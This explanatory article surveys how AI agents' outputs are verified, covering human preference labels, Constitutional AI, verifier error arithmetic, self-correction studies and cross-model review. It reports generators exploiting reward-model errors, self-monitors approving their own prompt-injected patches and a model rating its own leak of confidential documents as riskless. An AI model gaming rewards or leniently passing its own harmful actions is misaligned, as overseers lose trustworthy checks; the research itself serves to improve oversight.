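# How AI agents came to check their own work, and which checks can be trusted

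## What does it mean to verify an agent's output, and why did people stop doing all of it?

In artificial intelligence, verification means deciding whether a model's output is right. The models here are mostly large language models, programs that learn to continue a text by training on very large amounts of text. An AI agent is such a model with tools that let it search and edit files, run commands and act on the results, over many steps and without a person choosing each one. Until a few years ago, people did most of the checking. Their share is shrinking because agents produce more work than people can read, and some of that work is too difficult for its readers to assess. Tests, proof checkers, other models and sometimes the same model do the rest, and their reliability varies widely.

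The *generator* is the model or agent that produces the work. The *verifier* is anything that returns a verdict on it, whether a person, a model, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. *Ground truth* is whether the work really does what somebody wanted, regardless of the verdict. A verifier can accept bad work or reject good work. For example, a program can pass every test and still lose a customer's data if no test covers that case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives an example of the opposite error, in which a checker that compares strings marks "0.5" wrong because the answer key holds "1/2".

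*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, describes a verifier as a function that maps a context and a candidate to a score. For a coding agent, the context would be the request and the existing code, the candidate would be the proposed change, and the score might be a pass or fail.

People use that score in three ways, and the same mistake does a different amount of harm in each. The first is to choose or revise an answer. The generator makes many attempts and the verifier picks among them, or the agent reads an error message and tries again. The choice among attempts can greatly affect accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems, but its most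 common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

Verdicts also serve as rewards in training, which pushes the generator to earn higher ones. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of the checks that agents write for themselves, notes that when agents build their own training data, a wrong verifier can repeatedly reward a violation or discard a valid solution. The remaining use is acceptance, the decision to merge the code or publish the proof. Wrongly rejecting a good attempt does little harm if the generator can make another, but wrongly accepting a bad one at this last stage sends it to whoever relies on the result.

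### How human labels worked

The older arrangement began with reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to receive more. In a game with a score, the reward is obvious. Nobody can write down a reward for a backflip or a helpful answer, though most people can recognize a good one. Having a person score every attempt was impractical because the systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called that "prohibitively expensive" and trained a model to score attempts in the person's place.

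Their contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network, the *reward model*, then learned to give each clip a score that would explain the choices. If r(A) is the total reward the network predicts over clip A, the assumed link between scores and choices is

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

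This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo rating system used in chess. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Fitting the network means adjusting it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over all of them. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right choice is obvious.

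The agent trained on the predicted scores while people went on comparing new clips. Half an hour to five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks. Even in 2017, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and a model of their judgement scored the rest.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine yields 36 comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained the generator on the reward model's scores. A generator trained hard enough against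 a reward model ends up exploiting its errors, so the team added a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The labels recorded the preferences of a particular set of contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues held out one group of labelers and fitted a reward model to the others, it predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, close to the rate at which the contractors agreed. But a reward model fitted to the contractors' choices has no better standard to learn from.

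### A model applies written principles

Anthropic removed people from part of this loop at the end of 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps preference learning but changes who does the labelling. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harmlessness in ordinary language. In the first phase, a model answered prompts that people or other models had designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, repeating the process several times. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

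The reinforcement learning phase followed the older method. The newly trained model produced two responses to a prompt. A separate feedback model received both, along with a principle such as which response is less harmful, and assigned a probability to each option. The team then fitted the reward model using these probabilities instead of human choices about harmlessness. The training data still included 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, alongside 182,831 model-made comparisons for harmlessness. Crowdworkers also did the final evaluation and found the new models less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

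The evidence for the written self-criticism was weaker. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, asking for the rewrite without a critique worked about as well. The experiment did establish a change in the human job. People stated the standard once, a model applied it about 180,000 times, and people checked at the end how the result behaved.

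### Cost, delay, volume and difficulty

Two of the reasons Bai and colleagues gave for wanting this are practical. Model feedback may be more efficient to collect than human feedback, which typically involved tens of thousands of labels. It is also quicker to change, since a developer can change the objective by editing a principle and regenerating the labels instead of asking contractors for new ones.

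With coding agents, the pressure to review less comes from the volume of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, from OpenAI (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), argues for automated review on the grounds that the amount of code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes large organisations where review capacity was already scarce before agents began proposing changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026, in which 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Asked what made review hard, 55% pointed to large changes or changes across many files, and 51% to spotting problems in code that looks plausible. These are opinions from a volunteer sample,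 so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

A cruder sign of the bottleneck is that releases have grown much less than commits (individual saved changes). *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in which autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by 30%. The gap could also come from coordination and deployment, which happen between a commit and a release, or from commits becoming smaller. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if writing code had sped up and checking it had not.

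OpenAI responded by having a model review code. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that the model checks every internal pull request (a proposed code change awaiting approval) and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. Those reactions show that developers found the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the model missed.

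More money or more reviewers would ease cost, delay and volume, but would do less about the fourth reason, which is that people may look carefully and still miss the fault. The best early evidence comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. To know what the bugs were, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code that ChatGPT had written and to record what they had done. The contractors were also supposed to confirm that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three tries, which biased the test against the models.

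Other contractors then reviewed the code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred a model's critique to a human's in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attributed the human shortfall mainly to shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge of particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of some of the bugs. They also thought one could surely find people who would beat the models, so the finding is about the reviewers a company actually employs.

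CriticGPT was also tested on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When it raised a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so in 6% of cases. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% isn't limited to flagged answers. A confident critique may also sway the reviewer.

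CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did, though less often than plain ChatGPT. Contractors who worked from its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false complaints. The code samples were short, none spanned several files, and the models are now several generations old. But the results showed that human labels can be wrong too, and that by 2024 they were already not always better than a model's.

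### Four signals that stand in for a label

In *self-critique*, a model judges its own output by reading it, without outside evidence, as in the critique step of Constitutional AI. Self-critique requires almost no resources and can be used on any task. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks verifiers by where their standard comes from, and it ranks self-critique lowest because the model produces both the work and the reasons for approving it.

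A *learned verifier* is a model trained to score outputs. When its scores are used to train a generator, it is called a reward model, as above. It can grade outputs that nobody could write a test for, such as an explanation or a design. Yin's objection applies in a milder form, because a second language model is external to the generator, but the two may well be wrong about the same things if they learned from similar text.

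*Execution feedback* is evidence from running the work, such as test results, error messages, or the final state of a system. A test compares the result with an expected answer, and the source of that answer is called the *oracle*. For math problems with numerical answers, comparing the answer with an answer key serves the same purpose. Models for mathematics and code are now trained largely with checks like these. Gupta and Joshi describe how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the DeepSeek-R1 model popularized in 2025, replaced the learned reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests.

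*Formal proof checking* requires the most of the generator, which has to write its argument in a language such as Lean. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Gupta and Joshi note that the checker certifies only the proof of the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses what its author meant.

Wan and colleagues found that, across their robot verifiers, the easier verdicts are to get and the more plentiful they are, the less you can learn about the task from a high score. Mathematics and code partly avoid this tradeoff, because running a program or checking a proof is easy and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The difficult part is writing a correct test or theorem statement, which a person or model still has to do.

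### What a pass is worth

A verifier can pass work that is wrong (a *false acceptance*) or fail work that is right (a *false rejection*). The human reviewers compared with CriticGPT tended towards false acceptances because they overlooked real bugs, while the models' invented bugs pushed them towards false rejections. A single accuracy figure hides the difference between these errors. It also hides how much of the incoming work was right to begin with, which matters more in practice.

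Suppose a share p of a generator's outputs is right. Right outputs pass the verifier with probability a, and wrong ones pass with probability f. Then the share of accepted work that is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

A verifier's approval is less reliable on harder tasks, even if its error rates stay the same, because there is more wrong work for it to let through. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right work and 10% of wrong work, so a = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If the generator is right a fifth of the time, then out of 1,000 outputs the verifier passes 180 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 180 of the 260 accepted outputs are right, or 69%. On a much harder task, where the generator is right 2% of the time, the same verifier passes 18 of the 20 right outputs and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 18 of the 116 accepted outputs are right, or about 16%.

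A share as low as 2% is plausible. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how an AI system went through 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, and human experts examined what it found. The experts classed 13 of the conjectures, just under 2%, as addressed, and eight of those already had solutions in the literature. Stronger models have presumably raised that figure since, but people tend to give stronger models harder problems.

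The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves from Bayes' rule that a pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by a/f. The verifier in the example has a ratio of 9, so a pass turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 into 9 to 49. The table shows it alongside two real verifiers whose error rates Gupta and Joshi report. Those rates come from different test sets, so the rows illustrate the arithmetic but can't be used to rank the products.

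| Verifier | a | f | a/f | Share right after a pass, p = 0.2 | Share right after a pass, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 69% | 16% |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 problems | 0.838 | 0.336 | 2.5 | 38% | 5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned verifier for mathematics | 0.608 | 0.02 | 30 | 88% | 38% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects nearly four in ten right answers, but it is still the much better filter because it accepts so few wrong ones. When wrong answers are common, halving f, the share of wrong answers accepted, improves the accepted set as much as doubling a, the share of right answers accepted. A verifier that already accepts most right answers cannot double a.

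Making more attempts does not get around this. Iyengar analyzes a system that draws many candidates and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. With p = 0.02 and the example verifier, the system submits a correct candidate 1.8% of the time with one attempt and 11% with ten. Additional attempts only make the verifier more likely to accept something, so the figure levels off at the same 16%.

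Adding a second verifier helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checks, each with a ratio of 9, multiply the odds by 81, so the probability for the hard task rises from 16% with one check to 62% with two. But language-model judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 got past at least six of eight judges, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

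The values of a and f also change with the task. *Variation in Verification* (2025) shows that language-model verifiers recognise correct answers less often as problems get harder, and that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. A verifier tested on last year's generator and easy problems is therefore likely to make more errors when it judges this year's generator on hard ones.

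## Can a model find the mistakes in its own work?

Self-critique would be the most convenient check if it worked, and in 2023 it looked as if it might. In Self-Refine, published that year by Madaan and colleagues, a model answers, criticises its own answer and rewrites it, as many times as the user likes. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent that fails a task writes itself a note about what went wrong and reads the note before trying again. Both groups reported clear improvements.

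The hope that models could correct their own work rested on the fact that checking a solution usually takes less work than finding one. Anyone can confirm that a finished sudoku obeys the rules. If language models were better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference called the *generation-verification gap*, a model could improve its work by judging it and trying again. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that this argument applies to language models, because it concerns the number of steps an algorithm needs, and a model that answers by approximate recall isn't running the checking algorithm.

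### Revision without an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined where the reported gains came from. Reflexion and a similar method, RCI, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The loop ended once the model was right, so a revision could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same help, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

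The researchers then removed the answer key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, a setup they call *intrinsic self-correction*. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% on the mathematics and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the mathematics and from 82.0% to 80.0% on CommonSenseQA. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the mathematics, and rewording the request for a review did not restore its accuracy. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its mathematics answers. When it changed one, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

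The collapse on CommonSenseQA probably happened because the wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, and a request to review an answer nudges the model towards picking a different one. The large gain with the answer key is suspicious because, as Stechly and colleagues point out, anybody can solve a multiple-choice question by elimination if told after each guess whether it was right.

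Self-Refine had a different problem. In one constrained-writing task, the request for feedback spelled out requirements that the original request had left vague. With the original prompts, Huang and colleagues found that revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements in the first request, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

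Stechly and colleagues wanted problems that GPT-4 could not have memorised and that a program could check exactly, so they used puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its vocabulary disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution and a checker passed or criticised it, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of 100 puzzles solved under each setup, followed by GPT-4's error rates when it acted as the checker.

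| Puzzle | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and names the first error | 15 separate tries, program picks | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 96% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 15% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 97% | 0.5% |

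Self-critique hurt results in graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing links that did not exist, and then produced worse ones. It approved about 4% of correct colourings and 6.5% of incorrect ones, so its approval lowered the odds that a colouring was right. In Blocksworld, where self-critique helped, approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.6. In the Game of 24 it multiplied them by 7.6, but only one first attempt in twenty was right, so most of the answers GPT-4 approved were still wrong.

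Most of the gain from the program came from its verdict rather than its explanations. On three of the four kinds of puzzle, GPT-4 did better with 25 separate tries and no feedback than with 15 rounds in which the program named the first error each time. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of puzzles when the program named the error and 60% when it only reported that the plan was wrong. A good explanation can therefore matter on a task the model can partly do.

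None of these experiments trained a model to correct itself, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. But they show why claims of successful self-correction should be checked. Researchers may have used an answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, or the critique may have included instructions that belonged in the original request.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may fail to correct its work because it can't detect the error or because it can't fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first wrong step in each. Some of the mistakes are easy to see, as when the model is sorting four words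 and has only three by the fourth step. For four of the five task types, at least three people without special expertise read each solution and agreed almost perfectly on where it went wrong.

Five models then tried to find the same steps. GPT-4 did best, correctly identifying the first wrong step or reporting that there was none 52.9% of the time. Asking about each step separately turned up more errors but also produced more false alarms on sound solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra question gives the model another chance to find fault. But when they told a model where the error was and had it continue from that point, accuracy rose on all five tasks, and few correct answers became wrong.

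GPT-4 missed the errors because it wasn't good enough at checking solutions. Bias toward its own work can't be the reason, since another model wrote them.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) distinguish between noticing that an answer is wrong and locating the faulty step. They had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write their reasoning as separate numbered steps. When the answer key showed that a final answer was wrong, the model picked out its first bad step, and the system discarded that step and everything after it, then continued from the last good one. This raised accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Any method that allows retries and stops at the right answer would produce some of that gain, but the models also located errors better in numbered steps than in continuous text.

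So a model can do a lot to correct its work when told only that it is wrong. Samanta and colleagues found that their method still improved on its starting results without the answer key, though in some cases only slightly, while other self-correction systems could break more answers than they fixed. The hard part is deciding whether anything needs fixing, which a coding agent can learn from a failing test.

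### The same patch, rated in three places

A model that is bad at finding errors would miss them in anyone's work. A separate worry is that a model judges its own work more gently because it produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested for this leniency by keeping the work the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation.

The code-correctness experiment used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. The researchers chose issues that an older model, Llama-70B, had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. A model received an issue and the relevant files, wrote a patch, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

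The model rated the patch in one of three settings. In a *fresh context*, the patch appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the model had written it. In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response. In the previous-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's earlier response, and the user then asked for a rating.

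To compare the settings, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that failed, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5, and ratings that place every passing patch above every failing one give 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means that, given a working patch and a failing one, it ranked them in the wrong order about 1%, 8% and 11% of the time. Outside the fresh context, ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. The bias therefore mainly produces false acceptances, and an agent that asks itself whether it has finished is more likely to stop with a broken patch.

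On this set of issues, GPT-5 in a fresh context could tell its working patches from its broken ones almost perfectly by reading them. The tasks are too different from the puzzles GPT-4 failed to check for a direct comparison, but the old results clearly can't be used to predict what a newer model can do under good conditions.

The drop appeared only when the model that wrote the patch also rated it, which suggests that the wording of the follow-up question wasn't the cause. When Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in the same formats, including one that presented them as Claude's own earlier responses, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Developers usually test a monitor on stored examples that other models or people wrote, so a self-monitoring system can score higher in testing than it will in use.

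Telling a model outright who wrote the code made little difference to its risk ratings. Khullar and colleagues took a set of insecure patches and varied only the prompt. In one version they told the model it had written the code, in another they told it a different model had, and in a third they named no author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn. The researchers also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

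The shift can be large enough to reverse a decision. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads. In an office email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had disclosed them itself.

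The experiments used short conversations with simple prompts, so they don't show how big the effect is at the end of a long coding session. Khullar and colleagues also don't establish what causes it. But it is easy to avoid by copying the work into a new conversation and asking the model to check it there. Developers may be tempted to stay in the same conversation, since a follow-up question is simpler to build and can reuse earlier computation.

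### Loyalty or taste

Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same piece of work. Most research on *self-preference* instead asks a model to choose between its own work and someone else's, and those results are much more mixed.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked 20 models to judge pairs of answers to everyday requests. They used only pairs that two other models had scored nearly equally. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear lean. At one extreme, LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders in 74% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, the same measure for an arbitrarily designated answer was 43%. At the other extreme, the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 19% and 42%.

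That comparison with arbitrary answers from other models doesn't, however, show whether a judge favors its answers because they are its own or because they have qualities it favors in any answer. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them will often pick its own work, whether or not it can identify the author.

Models' apparent ability to recognise their own code seems to come mostly from a preference for longer programs. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models could recognise programs they had written. Shown a single program, five models did barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy between 49% and 58%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on a model's own programs with the rate on other models' programs, so a model that always answers "no" scores 50%.) GPT-5 never claimed a program as its own in 1,668 tries. When the models had to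 pick their own program out of a pair, most of them tended to choose the longer one, so models that write long programs seemed to recognise their own work, while models that write short ones scored below chance.

Barkhordar and Thapa then asked models which of two programs was better, without saying who had written them. They found one clear case of self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63% of the time. The researchers then removed comments, documentation and type annotations and gave the variables neutral names, without changing what the programs did. Claude now chose its own program 48% of the time, and Gemini chose Claude's 49% of the time. Claude had apparently favored its own code because it was well documented. Most of the models tested were small or fast versions, and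 the programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines.

Barkhordar and Thapa's finding does not conflict with the drop that Khullar and colleagues measured. Khullar's team compared ratings of the same patch in different settings, so a change in style could not explain the drop. Barkhordar and Thapa presented every program in a new conversation, the setting in which GPT-5 had judged its own patches well. The two studies suggest that a model seldom recognizes its own code from the code alone but judges it more leniently when the conversation shows that the model wrote it.

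*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) is harder to reconcile with these findings, because its models did judge their work in the same conversation where they wrote it. The tasks had rules that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. When a draft broke a rule, the researchers prepared an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. They asked the original model, which had written the draft, whether to accept the edit, and asked a different model the same question in a new conversation. Over 85 drafts, the original models rejected 15.3% of the good fixes and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance, and a bias toward their own work would have made the original models reject more fixes than the others. In 38 of the 39 rejections by the original models,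 the stated reason was a flaw in the edit, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme scheme.

Those figures make the comparison look more precise than it is. The models that wrote the drafts rejected fixes at similar rates across all four families, but the outside models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%, so the result depends heavily on which outsider judged which draft. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. They also used mid-range models, because stronger ones break too few of the rules. Still, a plausible reason for the difference from the SWE-bench result is that a question about one edit to one rule leaves less room for a generous answer than a request for an overall mark. If so, a developer who must use self-review would do better to ask about specific requirements than whether the work is good.

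### When a model's confidence is informative

Even an unreliable judge can be useful if it is more confident when it is right. A system could then act on the confident answers and pass the rest to a person. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, then judged whether each of its answers was true or false. Phalod used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence.

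The result depended on the kind of question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the best model, Qwen-7B, ranked its right answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions, the figure was 0.67. The difference is larger in practice. If Qwen-7B answered only when it was most confident, it could answer 46% of the ARC-Challenge questions with an error rate of no more than 10%, but only 0.3% of the TruthfulQA questions.

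A likely reason is that a model can notice a slip in reasoning when it rereads its work, but a false belief still looks true. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, since the two tests also differ in other ways. On the misconceptions, the smallest model, TinyLlama, had an AUROC of 0.36, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Size wasn't the only factor, since an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell below 0.5 on both tests when given the standard prompt. Rewording the question raised one Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

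A developer can also estimate whether an answer is right without asking the model a second question. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write, so the developer can add up the log-probabilities of the words in each option and compare the chosen option's total with the others. For Qwen-7B, this method gave an AUROC of 0.75 on the science questions, lower than the self-check, and 0.74 on the misconceptions, higher than the self-check. A developer should therefore compare the two methods on the task at hand before adopting a self-check.

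### What a second reviewer adds

If a model has the same blind spots when reviewing its work as when writing it, the obvious next step is to have a different model do the review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ten review arrangements on 30 artifacts: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Across 900 review sessions, some reviewers were Claude, in the original conversation or a new one, and others were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash.

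Starting a new conversation made little difference by itself here. Claude found 27% of the planted errors per review in a fresh session and 28% in the session where it had done the work. A somewhat larger share of the errors it reported were real in the fresh session, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Claude also didn't see the original request in the fresh session, which may have hurt its performance. Asking Claude to review a second time in the same session gave the worst results of all ten arrangements.

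Adding a different model helped more. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). This may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since it found 64 errors alone, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. A fair test compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a gap that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

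Song also reports problems with the records behind the comparison. The Claude sessions left no raw output. The program that ran them also transcribed the findings into files, and in several runs all 30 files carry the same timestamp. Song threw out one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The remaining Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best run. An automatic matcher decided whether a complaint corresponded to a planted error, partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean. Claude wrote 20 of the 30 reviews in the best run in English, so the matcher could have undercounted the errors it found. The result is a reason to try a strong second model, but the 14-point gain is too uncertain to use in planning.

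Even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. How much a second reviewer helps depends on how far the two miss the same things, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose the first reviewer misses a share m₁ of errors and the second a share m₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.21 = 10.5 percentage points, for a total of 19.5%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new and the figure stays at 30%. An error the first reviewer misses therefore has a 30% chance of getting past an independent second reviewer, but a 65% chance when the correlation is 0.5.

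A less able reviewer can therefore be the better addition if its misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's. With a correlation of 0.5, replacing the second reviewer with one that misses only 20% of mistakes lowers the share of mistakes that both reviewers miss to about 15%. Keeping a second reviewer that misses 30% but reducing the correlation to 0.1 lowers that share to about 11%.

Song's counts allow the same calculation for real reviewers. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If those misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of the 85 they did find. The correlation between their misses is roughly 0.3, so the two models shared some blind spots, but far from all.

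Other evidence suggests that the overlap may be growing. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance alone would give about 33%. Larger and more accurate models made fewer errors, but their errors were more strongly correlated. A developer who picks the two best models available may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

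In a small test, Zietsman (2026) had four AI reviewers, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, read five functions five times each. Each function broke a professional convention. All four reviewers caught an electricity-billing error every time. In a function for aircraft fuel reserves, the bug swapped the required times for jets and piston aircraft. Gemini caught it in all five runs, while Claude described the swapped values as the official rule all five times. A medical function accepted a code for the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding guidelines forbid. No reviewer caught that error in any of the 20 runs.

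Prewritten tests caught all five bugs, as expected, since they targeted those exact bugs. An earlier trial was accidentally more informative, because the comments above Zietsman's functions stated the conventions and Claude was checking the code against those comments. After Zietsman replaced the comments with neutral descriptions, Claude missed an error in an interest-rate calculation in all five runs and instead criticized how the inputs were sorted.

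## How are verifiers trained, and what happens when a model is optimised against one?

The reviewers in the last section were general-purpose models working from a prompt. A learned verifier, by contrast, is trained on examples of work that has already been graded. The main designs differ in whether the grades cover the final answer or each step, and in whether the verifier writes anything before it gives a score.

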